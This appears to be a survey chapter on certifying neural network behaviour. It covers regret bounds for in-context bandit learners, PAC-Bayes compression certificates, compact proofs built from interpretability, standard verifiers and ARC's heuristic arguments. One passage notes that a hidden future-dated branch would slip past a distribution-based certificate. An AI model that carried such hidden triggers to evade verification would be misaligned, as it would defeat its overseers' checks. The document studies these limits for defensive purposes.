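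In practice, 100,000 training records were enough. Lin and colleagues trained a small eight-layer transformer on that many records of LinUCB choosing among ten actions, each 200 rounds long. Over 500 simulated runs, the transformer's regret was close to LinUCB's and lower than that of Thompson sampling, which works like posterior sampling but here started from a prior that did not match how the problems were drawn. On a simpler problem, a slot machine with five arms, the transformer's regret curve coincided with that of the algorithm it imitated. When the training records came from purely random play, with the best action as the label, the transformer kept up with posterior sampling for only about 30 rounds.

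The guarantee is an average over the training environments, so it resembles a bound on Bayesian regret. It does not extend to other environments. In early experiments, Lin and colleagues found that their transformers did poorly when the rewards followed a different distribution than in training or the run was longer, though Lee and colleagues' model succeeded on some new kinds of task. It is hard to predict whether a model will do well in a new environment without knowing what algorithm its weights carry out, and Lin and colleagues leave finding that algorithm as an open question.

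### The measured regret of language models

Commercial language models are trained on text of every kind, and no theorem describes the algorithm they learn. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, therefore measured the models' regret directly. Each round, they gave a model the past losses of two actions, on a scale from 0 to 10, and asked for the probability with which it would choose each action next. They did not tell the model to minimise regret. The losses were random in some runs and followed a straight line or a sine wave in others.

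One study compared language models with two standard algorithms. Follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) favours actions with low total losses but penalises extreme choices, and Hedge is one version of it. Follow-the-perturbed-leader (FTPL) adds random noise to each action's total loss and picks the action with the lowest result. In runs of up to 200 rounds, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o mostly had sublinear regret, and GPT-4 sometimes did better than both algorithms.

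To keep the prompts short in runs of 500 rounds, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the total loss of each action. They then fitted a curve of the form tᵇ to its regret after t rounds, where an exponent b below 1 suggests sublinear regret.

| Loss sequence | GPT-4o | FTRL | FTPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Random, Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Straight line | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
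| Sine wave | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Doubling the length of a run multiplies the regret by 1.8 if the exponent is 0.85, and by 1.4 if it is 0.5, as in Hedge's bound. But a curve fitted to 500 rounds cannot show what happens after a million, and Park and colleagues say they do not aim to settle whether these models are no-regret learners.

Park and colleagues also looked for loss sequences that would make the models fail. When the better action alternated from round to round, GPT-4 detected the pattern and had low regret. It failed when they added some noise to the alternation, and when an adversary always gave a loss of 10 to the action GPT-4 was more likely to choose and 0 to the other. In both cases, they could not reject the hypothesis that regret grew linearly. Random choice matters against this adversary because an agent that always chooses deterministically loses 10T over T rounds. The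 losses of the two actions add up to 10T, so the better one loses at most 5T, and the agent's regret is at least 5T.

Park and colleagues also fitted a simple model of decision-making to GPT-4's behaviour. In this model, called follow-the-perturbed-leader (FTPL), the agent adds noise to each action's total loss and picks the action with the lowest result. The fitted model predicted GPT-4's regret well on the ordinary sequences but badly on the two where GPT-4 failed. An interpretability researcher's account of a network's algorithm can therefore fit almost all the inputs tried and still be wrong on the ones that matter for a regret bound.

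Training can also target regret directly. Park and colleagues designed a loss that penalises high regret on randomly generated sequences and needs no labels for the best action. Small transformers trained with this loss had sublinear regret on both sequences on which GPT-4 had failed.

*When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) tests hybrid agents, in which a language model estimates how good each option is and a separate rule makes the choice. One hybrid had the lowest average regret on two tasks in which rewards depended on language (2.6 and 35.6). On a task with a nonlinear reward, LinUCB's regret grew linearly, while the language-model agents' regret stayed sublinear. In every case, one of the two hybrids did at least as well as agents in which the language model picked the option itself. A hybrid is easier to analyse because programmers wrote the rule that makes the choice, but any theorem about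 it would still need an assumption about the accuracy of the estimates.

The models that Park and colleagues tested are several generations old, and current ones may handle these sequences better. But a new measurement would still cover only the sequences that someone tried.

### Certificates from compression

Statisticians can use a family of theorems called PAC-Bayes bounds to get a guarantee for a trained network without knowing how it works, provided that the network has a short description. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

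Take a network chosen in advance, whose answers earn a reward between 0 and 1, and try it on m random prompts. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its measured average reward exceeds its true average by more than s is at most e^(−2ms²). This reasoning fails if training has used the same prompts to select the network, because among many candidates some will look good by luck. The remedy is to divide up the permitted chance of error δ among all possible networks before seeing any prompts. A network with a description of C bits receives the share δ/2^C. As long as no description is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2ms²) equal to δ/2^C gives

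s = √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

With probability at least 1 − δ, every network's true average reward is then at least its measured average minus its own s. The penalty s is larger for networks with longer descriptions because there are more such networks.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, adapted this argument to language models that practise on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Their theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

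true reward ≥ measured reward − Δ(1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

Here m is the number of training prompts, n is the number of answers the model generates for each, and Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. The term 1/√n accounts for the randomness of the answers, and 2 ln C accounts for marking where a description ends. C counts only the bits needed to describe how this training changed the weights, since the theorem takes the original model as given. This is valid only if the original model did not depend on the prompts, a condition that may not hold if the model had already seen similar problems on the web.

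Suppose there are 10,000 prompts, so many answers per prompt that 1/√n is negligible, rewards of 0 or 1, and δ = 0.05. A change of 100 bits then lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and a change of 1,000 bits lowers it by 19. A change of a million bits lowers it by more than 100 points, which makes the bound vacuous, meaning that it would be true of any network. Ordinary fine-tuning changes far more than a million bits.

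Zhu and colleagues therefore compressed the change as far as they could. They trained a teacher model normally, then trained a student to copy it while adjusting very few numbers, in the extreme case just one, and rounded the results. The teacher adds nothing to the penalty, because the theorem does not depend on how training found the student. The students' changes were on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, and the students kept 84–97% of the accuracy of standard fine-tuning. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the original model and within 6–11% of the fine-tuned model's measured accuracy. These were the first non-vacuous bounds for this kind of training in models with billions of weights.

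For models trained from scratch, C has to cover the whole network. Rounding the weights can shrink the description to about four bits per weight with little loss in performance, but its length still grows with the number of weights, however little they have learned. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes the training process instead of the weights. A student model proposes examples from its own predictions, using reproducible random numbers, and a teacher picks one for the student to train on. The description records only the teacher's picks. Anyone with the starting weights, the random seed and this list can rebuild the student exactly.

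When student and teacher agree, almost any proposal will do, so recording the choice takes very few bits. The more they disagree, the more bits it takes. Qiu and colleagues measure this disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, roughly the number of bits needed to turn a sample from the student into a sample from the teacher. For large language models trained with an efficient balance of size and data, the full description comes to about one bit per weight. Since the penalty grows with the square root of C, cutting the description from four bits per weight to one roughly halves the penalty. The resulting bounds are the best so far for language models with billions of weights. They are better than the bounds from four-bit rounding would be even if rounding did not make the model any worse.

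The bounds also become tighter as models grow, if the training data grow with them. At the same loss, larger models have shorter descriptions than smaller ones, despite having more weights. So the number of weights is a poor guide to how much a network has learned, and what a network does may have a fairly short description even if the network is too large to check weight by weight. But no one can tell what the network does from a list of accepted proposals. In both methods, the guarantee applies to the compressed student, not to the teacher it copies.

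Testing on fresh data, when available, gives a stronger guarantee than the compression bound. With 10,000 new prompts, Hoeffding's inequality alone gives a penalty of 1.2 points, regardless of description length. The compression bound is useful mainly because it reuses the training prompts. Neither method comes close to certifying a failure rate of one in a billion.

Both guarantees also hold only for the distribution that supplied the prompts. The 2032 branch in Hilton's example would add very little to a billion-bit description and would not change any reward on today's prompts, so the certificate would be nearly the same with or without it. Zhu and colleagues give a version of their theorem for a new distribution, but it requires a labelled sample from that distribution. The bound then no longer depends on the description length, so it is equivalent to an ordinary test on that sample.

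Their theorem also covers interactions of several turns, so measurements could in principle be used to bound a network's Bayesian regret, which is its average regret over randomly drawn environments. The theorem does not apply if the environments change between training and use.

### Matching the weights to a known algorithm

Analyzing a network's weights might establish how it behaves on histories that no sample contains. Suppose such an analysis has shown that the network's choices are always close to Hedge's. It is then simple to work out how much of Hedge's regret bound carries over to the network.

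After any given history of losses, Hedge has a list of probabilities for its options, and the network has another. Let d be the largest amount of probability that anyone would have to move between options to turn Hedge's list into the network's, over all possible histories. If losses lie between 0 and 1, moving an amount d raises the expected loss by at most d. The worst case is a move from options that lose 0 to options that lose 1. Adding up T rounds gives

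network's regret ≤ Hedge's regret + dT

With ten options, 10,000 rounds and d = 0.01, the network's regret is at most 107 + 100 = 207. This holds even against an adversary who reacts to the network, because Hedge's bound applies to every sequence of losses, including the one the network faces.

The extra term grows in proportion to T, so for any fixed d above zero it eventually exceeds Hedge's regret bound. Over a million rounds, Hedge's bound is 1,073, and d = 0.01 adds 10,000. The total grows as √T only if d shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

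An error of 0.01 is already a demanding target, because Hedge's probabilities depend on each option's total loss so far. In the 10,000-round example, the learning rate is 0.043. If two options are tied and the rest are far behind, an error of 1 in either of their totals shifts about 0.011 of the probability from one to the other. The network would therefore have to track the difference between the two totals to within about 1, even when both have reached several thousand.

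A network can also have low regret without resembling Hedge. GPT-4 did well on the alternating losses because it predicted them, which Hedge cannot do. The inequality is sufficient for low regret but not necessary.

If actions affect later rounds, small differences cost more. Imagine running the network and a known algorithm side by side for H steps on the same random numbers, so that as long as their histories agree, they choose differently with probability at most d at each step. If they first part at step t, the network may earn nothing from then on, which costs it at most H − t + 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Adding up all the steps gives an expected loss of at most

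d × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = dH(H + 1)/2

For d = 0.001 and H = 100, this is about 5 out of a possible 100. Lin and colleagues use the same kind of step-by-step comparison in their proof, which is one reason their bound contains T². The formula also applies to slot machines, because an agent sees only the reward of the arm it pulled, so each choice affects what it knows later.

Traps make the requirement stricter still. In the same example, the chance that the network deviates from the algorithm at least once in 100 steps can be as high as 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. The network may therefore enter a trap with that probability even if the algorithm never does. Keeping the risk below one in a million requires a d of about 10⁻⁸. This would be a problem for a network that imitated the delegating agent, because the agent's safety guarantee depends on never taking an action that its adviser would avoid,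 and even a small probability of such an action breaks the guarantee.

All of this requires d to hold on every history the network can reach, not just on average over test histories. A network whose average difference from Hedge is 0.001 may copy Hedge perfectly on 999 histories out of 1,000 and do the opposite on the last, and an adversary could steer it towards that one. The imitation theorem by Lin and colleagues needs only an average difference, so its guarantee holds only on average.

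With ten options and losses of 0 or 1, there are 1,024 possible outcomes per round and about 10³⁰¹ possible histories after 100 rounds, far too many to check one by one. Interpretability could reduce this number. If an analysis of the weights proved that the network's choice depends only on the ten options' total losses, there would be at most 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, cases. That is still too many to run, but the network's choice probabilities change smoothly with the totals, so a proof could cover large groups of cases at once.

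Lin and colleagues show that weights with a very small d exist. They construct a transformer that matches a slightly randomised LinUCB as closely as desired on every history, and their regret theorem uses a version accurate to 1/T³. For 200 rounds, d is then at most one in 8 million, and the formula above gives an extra loss of 0.0025. But they designed these weights themselves, and training may find quite different ones that match LinUCB only on typical histories.

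Theory also gives the optimal weights for one very small network. Park and colleagues studied a transformer with a single attention layer and no softmax, trained to minimise squared regret on random losses. They proved that at the optimum it implements a form of FTRL, provided the losses of different actions are uncorrelated. The attention layer treats all past rounds equally and adds up their losses. The output is a negative multiple of the totals, cut back to fit an allowed range.

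Gradient descent may stop short of this optimum, but in such a small network an inspector could measure by how much. Suppose that the trained network does weigh all rounds equally, that its only error is in the weights that turn losses into outputs, and that this error changes the result for any list of losses by at most ε times the list's Euclidean length. If each round's list has length at most 1, the totals after t rounds have length at most t, so the output is off by at most εt. Restricting the output to the allowed range cannot increase this error. Over T rounds the extra loss is at most about εT²/2, which is 0.5 for T = 1,000 and an ε of one in a million. This bound holds for every possible history because it is calculated from the weights, not from a sample of histories. The calculation is this short only because the network does little more than add up its inputs. Current interpretability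 tools are far from certifying a useful d for a large language model.

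## Proofs built from an interpretation of the weights

Nobody can run a network on 10³⁰¹ histories, so a guarantee that covers them all has to come from reasoning about the weights. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows in a small case how an interpretation can shorten that reasoning. It proves lower bounds on the accuracy of networks like the one in Gross's talk, which output the largest of four numbers.

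### A program that cannot overstate the accuracy

The theorems guarantee the average performance of a network M, in the form E[f(x, M(x))] ≥ b. The score f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all inputs x are equally likely, so b is a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

A proof consists of a program, C, and a mathematical argument, Q. C reads a network's weights and returns a number, and Q proves that this number never exceeds the network's true average score, whatever the weights. Running C on a trained network gives the lower bound b for that network. Q is short compared with the list of weights, so the length of the whole proof is roughly the number of steps C takes.

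A program that ignores the weights and always returns 0 is a valid choice of C, but it guarantees nothing. A program that tries every input returns the exact accuracy but takes the most steps. Compact proofs lie between these extremes, taking far fewer steps than trying every input but usually giving a lower b.

Much of the skill lies in handling the parts of the network that the interpretation doesn't explain. Researchers often test an interpretation by ablating these parts, for example by setting them to zero, and checking that the network still works. C instead sets each unexplained part to whichever possible value most harms the right answer, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Suppose the explained parts put the right answer 7 points ahead of its nearest rival. If the unexplained parts can reduce this lead by at most 5 points, the network certainly answers correctly. If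 they might reduce it by 9, C counts the input as an error, although the network may well get it right.

The interpretation only guides the design of C. Q does not assume that the interpretation is true, so a mistaken one can make b low but cannot make the theorem false. Q does assume that the network's arithmetic is exact, and Gross and colleagues leave the rounding errors of real computers to future work.

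C finds a separate bound for each group of inputs, so anyone who expects some groups to be more common in use can reweight the groups to get a bound for that input distribution. The new bound may be poor if the distribution is concentrated on groups for which C's bounds are loose.

### What the attention head does

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starts, each on 384,000 random inputs, less than 2.5% of all possible inputs. The networks answer correctly 99.92% of the time on average. None has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block of neurons that follows attention in most transformers.

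A network this simple amounts to a few tables of numbers. The attention table is 64 by 64 and gives the attention score that each possible number receives, depending on which number comes last in the input, where the network produces its answer. The copying table, also 64 by 64, shows how much each number adds to each of the 64 output scores when the head attends to it. A third table gives the last number's direct effect on the output, which bypasses the head. Smaller tables account for the order of the numbers. The attention and copying tables have to be computed from the network's weights, each by multiplying several matrices.

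In the attention table, a number's score depends almost entirely on its size and rises by about 1.24 per unit. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, each number gets about e^1.24 ≈ 3.4 times the attention of a number smaller by one. A singular value decomposition splits any table into a sum of rank-one pieces, each a single column multiplied by a single row, starting with the largest. In these attention tables, the first piece is on average about 620 times as large as the second.

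In the copying table, every number from about 7 up adds more to its own output score than to any other. Copying can fail for smaller numbers, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one input in 7,000. The direct effect of the last number is small, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the influence of order on attention, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%.

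### From brute force to shorter proofs

Running the model on all 16,777,216 inputs takes an estimated 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) arithmetic operations. The first shortcut relies only on the fact that the output is an attention-weighted average plus a direct effect.

Take the input 40, 62, 3, 0, and ask whether the network prefers 62 to some wrong answer, such as 61. Ignoring order, the difference between their scores has the same sign as a sum with one term for each number:

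A(62) + A(40) + A(3) + A(0)

(Multiplying by the softmax denominator, which is always positive, removes the division, and each term can include a share of the direct effect.) If the network scores 62 above the competing output on the two simpler inputs 40, 62, 40, 0 and 3, 62, 3, 0, then A(62) + 2A(40) + A(0) and A(62) + 2A(3) + A(0) are both positive. Their average is the sum for the original input, so the network also scores 62 higher there.

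C therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), assuming the worst possible order each time. This is called the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, here 64. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

The saving in computation grows with the length of the input. For networks that output the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof guarantees 88.4% accuracy and runs in under two minutes.

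The sub-cubic proof also uses the fact that larger numbers get more attention. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, attending to the largest number typically puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead of any rival. A smaller number given the same attention could favour a wrong answer by about 43 points. If it is only one below the largest, it gets about a third of the attention and could still favour a wrong answer by around 13 points. That figure falls to about 1.1 points if the number is three below the largest, and to 0.3 if it is four below. Once the gap is large enough, C can assume the worst smaller number instead of checking each one, which removes a dimension of cases.

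The number of operations falls to about 2²¹, or two million, but the average guarantee drops to 70.2%. C loses about 6.9% of the inputs because it counts an input as an error when the second-largest number is too close to the largest. Most of the remaining loss comes from bounding parts of the calculation separately.

The quadratic proofs go further by not multiplying out the attention table. They compute its main rank-one pieces and bound everything else.

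| Proof | Estimated operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Quadratic for attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% |
| Quadratic for attention and direct effect | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

With only 64 possible numbers, the quadratic proofs take almost as much computation as the sub-cubic one, and their advantage would appear only with a larger vocabulary. Even then, one step would still take a lot of computation, because Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to bound the copying table without multiplying it out. They connect this to a gap in their understanding of how the weights produce the copying.

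### The mean+diff trick

The difference between 70.2% and 34.9% in the table comes from one inequality. Let f(x, y) be how much the direct effect favours a wrong answer y when the last number is x, and let g(y, z) be how much the attention head favours y when the largest number is z. C needs an upper limit on f(x, y) + g(y, z) for all x, y and z, but checking all 64³ = 262,144 combinations takes too long.

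A shortcut is to find the largest value of f and the largest value of g separately and add them. This gives a valid upper bound on the sum, but the bound can be loose because the two largest values may belong to different wrong answers. Suppose that f rises from 0 to 10 as y goes from 0 to 63, and g falls from 0 to −10, each to within 0.1. The sum is then never more than 0.2, but the shortcut gives a bound of 10.2, because f can be as large as 10.1 and g as large as 0.1.

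The mean+diff trick first averages f over x. Call the result h(y). Then

max [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≤ max [h(y) + g(y, z)] + max [f(x, y) − h(y)]

because f is the sum of h and f − h. Each maximum on the right involves only two variables, so C needs a few passes over tables of 4,096 entries. In the example, h and g nearly cancel for each y, so the first maximum is at most 0.2. The second is also at most 0.2, since f barely depends on x. The limit is 0.4 instead of 10.2.

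The inequality holds for any f and g, but it helps only if f varies much less with x than with y, which interpretation can reveal. In these networks, the direct effect is mostly a slight preference for larger answers, whatever the last number is.

### Better interpretations give better bounds

The 151 networks differ in how well the interpretation fits them, so Gross and colleagues could test whether a closer fit improves the guarantee. They compared proofs of the same kind that treat the attention table as rank one. The guaranteed share of the true accuracy tended to be higher in networks where the ratio of the first rank-one piece to the second was larger. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the share was about 2 percentage points higher for each extra 100 in this ratio, and the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in that share across networks. For networks with longer inputs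 or more possible numbers, the ratio accounted for 22% to 42%.

The relation reverses across different kinds of proof. The proofs that use the most interpretation have the weakest guarantees because they are also the shortest, and a shorter description of the network leaves out more. For each proof, Gross and colleagues count the numbers that must be looked up instead of explained. Brute force treats the network as a list of 64 scores for each of 2²⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers in total. The cubic proof needs about 2¹⁴, and the shortest proofs need between 2¹² and 2¹³.

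### Structureless error

Gross and colleagues identify what they call structureless errors as the main obstacle to shorter proofs. These errors come from what is left of a matrix after its main pattern is removed. The attention table, for example, is a product of four matrices, each of which contains a strong pattern related to the sizes of numbers. When they removed these patterns, what remained looked like random noise.

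In the most closely examined network, multiplying out the four leftover matrices shows that they can change the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. A number's attention score rises by about 7 for each unit of size, so this error is equivalent to only about a quarter of a unit. It is difficult to prove that the error is small without doing the multiplication.

| Method | Limit on the error | In units of number size |
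|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out some of them | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four | 43 | 6 |
| Go through the matrices one at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four | 2,732 | 390 |

The largest singular value of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any list of numbers. A product of matrices can stretch a list by at most the product of their largest singular values, and it reaches this limit only if each matrix sends the direction it stretches most to the direction that the next one stretches most. Noise rarely lines up like this, but a proof has to allow for it unless something rules it out. With the limit of 2,732, C could not even rule out that the network attends more to 0 than to 63. Replacing a tighter limit with one of 97 in an otherwise similar proof reduced this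 network's guaranteed accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%.

A thousand error terms of size 0.01 can add up to 10 if they all have the same sign. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.3 (0.01 × √1,000). A proof that uses only the size of each term must allow for a total of 10.

The leftovers are not perfectly random. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four matrices with random values of the same sizes, the largest difference was about 1.31, give or take 0.13. The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the leftovers contain some structure that they did not identify. Still, treating the leftovers as random gives a much closer figure than any of the worst-case limits that take little compute.

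### Combining permutations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used compact proofs to decide between rival interpretations. Its networks receive two permutations of five objects (there are 120 possible) and should output the permutation that has the same effect as performing both in turn. Earlier researchers had published two different accounts of how such networks work.

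Wu and colleagues found a structure missing from both earlier accounts. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of points from a set that the permutations rearrange, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space. In a network with exactly this structure, the correct answer would score higher than any other answer by the same margin on all 14,400 inputs, so checking one input would show whether the network is right on all of them.

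C builds this idealised network, runs it once and calculates how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones on each input. Where the difference is smaller than the margin, the real network must be right. Comparing a network's choices with Hedge's follows the same plan, but here the two may differ widely on some inputs, and C counts those inputs as errors.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Brute force found an average accuracy of 100% and took 2.20 seconds per network. The compact proof took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, but for about half of them it guaranteed nothing. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks, they found that many of these failures occurred where a network lacked neurons for certain pairs of points or broke the pattern in another way. The average guarantee was 91.7% among the 55% of networks without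 such faults.

According to one of the earlier accounts, each neuron responds in the same way to all the permutations within certain sets, called cosets. A proof based on this account guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. The account's proponents had supported it with experiments that changed parts of a network and observed the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network that the account could not describe, and the results still supported it. However, a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one. The coset account describes real features of the neurons, and Wu and colleagues concede that their translation of it into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

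### Adding with an MLP

The largest-of-four networks have no MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a small transformer whose MLP has 512 neurons. The transformer adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. Each neuron adds up its inputs and applies ReLU, which outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Previous work had shown what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how the neurons compute the output from the input.

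Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, φ runs over a full circle, and k is a multiple of 2π/59. The right side is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59, so it works as a score for the answer c. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, at its own value of φ. The main network they studied does this for four values of k.

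To bound the error, C splits off the part of ReLU that is easy to handle. The remaining curve never has a slope steeper than 2, so its height cannot change much across a narrow rectangle. The calculation needs only the positions and widths of the rectangles, so it covers every a, b and c without running the network on any of them.

The bound C guarantees that the MLP's error in approximating the integral is at most 48% to 70% of the integral's typical size, depending on k. Brute force shows that the real error is between 3% and 5%. Much of the gap arises because errors partly cancel where the rectangles are packed too densely in one part of the circle and too thinly in the next. Yip and colleagues know no quick way to calculate how much the errors cancel. The bound also does not guarantee the accuracy of the whole network.

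The explanation applies to many other networks, but not all. Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had the expected pairing of frequencies in every neuron. Yip and colleagues checked cases in those 100 and found that the real errors were below 10% in 82% of them. For that 82%, the median upper limit on the error was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive method.

### Towards language models

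In all these studies, people had to design C by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate it automatically. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to rewrite another network's activations, at many layers at once, as combinations of a few features from a shared list. The proof follows these features from layer to layer. If the error entering a layer is at most ε, and the layer can magnify a difference by at most a factor K, then the error leaving it is at most

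Kε + t

where t measures how badly the features at one layer predict those at the next. With K = 2 and t = 0.01, the limit after ten layers is already about 10.

The study tested this on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. The bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. One cause is that several features often act on the same neuron, and ReLU makes their joint effect differ from the sum of their separate effects. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the feature activity at a neuron. Penalising interactions during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder still reproduced the activations almost as well. This shrinks the error term, but not enough to give an informative bound for the full model.

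Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compared several interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science. They consider compact proofs promising because such proofs reward both accuracy and simplicity, but they note that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models. Jaburi had worked on the permutation networks.

Some researchers choose or redesign networks so that claims about them are easier to check. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) examines whether a circuit from a small transformer makes the same decisions as a short reference program on every input in a specified set. An automated logic solver can check this when the circuit is small enough. The paper does not attempt to verify whole language models.

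### Standard verifiers

Most software for verifying neural networks addresses a narrower question than compact proofs do, typically whether any slight change to a particular photograph could alter the label a network gives it. The verifier starts with a small region of inputs around the photograph and calculates, layer by layer, a region that must contain all the resulting activations. If every output in the final region has the same label, no change within the starting region can alter the label.

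The simplest verifiers keep a lower and an upper limit for each activation. Suppose x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and a later layer computes x − x. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only limits gets a range from −0.2 to 0.2, because it doesn't record that both terms are the same number. Such errors grow from layer to layer, much as structureless errors do, and stay manageable mainly when the starting region is small. More sophisticated verifiers track some of these relations but need more computation. Gross and colleagues point out that verifiers usually rely on a network's architecture alone, whereas compact proofs use what the network has learned in its particular weights and cover the whole input distribution.

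In 2026, researchers began to apply verifiers to interpretations themselves. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies the simpler networks that researchers often substitute for parts of a language model because their features are easier to read. It calculates how far a substitute can differ from the original layer when synonyms replace words in a sentence. For one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, training the substitute with the verifier in mind cut the certified difference by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proven to stay among the strongest under such changes. This may reflect GPT-2 more than the substitute, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction 21% of the time.

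Ladner and Althoff had to treat each layer separately because their verifiers cannot yet handle the full model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also certifies findings in a region around one input, and has followed a region through up to four layers of an artificial transformer. Even certifying such regions through a full model would not guarantee its average behaviour, because small regions around known sentences leave out almost everything else people might type.

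### What AI theorem provers can change

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and they can write the proofs in a form that a computer can check. This could remove much of the human labour from compact proofs. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies for one toy task, and a new type of network needs new strategies. An AI system could search for interpretations, design C and prove Q. Nobody would need to trust the system, because a checker can confirm Q and the run of C regardless of their source. Gross began the project by asking what people would need in order to trust interpretations produced by a very capable AI system.

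An AI prover might also find better inequalities. The structureless error was 1.85, but a calculation that took little compute could only show that it was at most 97. Nobody has shown that 97 is the best bound possible with similar compute.

However, a prover cannot find a short proof if none exists. For any logical formula, one can build a neural network that misbehaves on some input exactly when the formula has a solution. Proving that the network never misbehaves then means proving that the formula has no solution. Most complexity theorists believe that NP differs from coNP, which implies that for some formulas even the shortest such proof is impractically long. If they are right, some networks are safe on every input but have no proof of it short enough to write down or check.

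That result concerns the hardest networks anyone could construct. Trained networks may be easier, though the leftovers in the attention table suggest that they are not always easy. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation, of a kind a human could understand, for why random errors don't build up across a network's layers. If the errors cancel only because they happen to be unrelated, the shortest proof may be almost as long as the full calculation. For such cases, Gross and colleagues suggest dropping the worst-case assumption and estimating what the noise typically does.

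## Heuristic arguments as estimates open to revision

ARC's approach begins by dropping the worst-case assumption. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues, partly from the proofs about the largest-of-four network, that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks because worst-case errors accumulate. This reflects a more general difficulty in proving that structure is absent. The decimal digits of pi look random, and about a tenth of the known ones are 0s. But when ARC gave this example, nobody could prove that the share stays at a tenth, because a proof would have to exclude every hidden pattern that might change it.

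In a heuristic argument, we assume there is no structure until someone points some out, and then we correct the estimate. Nobody has given a reason for pi to favour any digit, so we estimate that 1/10 of its digits are 0s.

### Counting twin primes

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) set out ARC's programme for turning such reasoning into mathematics in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Their first example follows a blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao and concerns twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 17 and 19.

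A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, but calculating how often x and x + 2 are both prime is extremely hard. The presumption of independence is the default of estimating the chance of two events both happening by multiplying their probabilities when nothing is known about how they are related. Here it gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)², or about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. For N = 1,000,000, that is about 5,240 pairs.

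The two events are related, because both depend on divisibility by small primes. If x is odd, so is x + 2. Both are odd half the time, while two unrelated numbers are both odd only a quarter of the time, so the estimate doubles. For any larger prime p, the chance that p divides neither of two unrelated numbers is (1 − 1/p)². For x and x + 2 it is 1 − 2/p, because p divides one of them for exactly two of the p possible remainders of x. The correction for p is the second chance divided by the first, which is 3/4 for p = 3, 15/16 for p = 5 and 35/36 for p = 7. Multiplying the corrections for 2, 3, 5 and 7 in turn gives 2, 1.5, 1.41 and 1.37, and the product converges to about 1.32 as more primes are included.

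This raises the estimate for a million to about 6,920, still below the true count of 8,169. Much of the remaining error comes from using 1/ln N for every number, although smaller numbers are more often prime. Adding up 1.32/(ln x)² over all x up to a million gives about 8,250.

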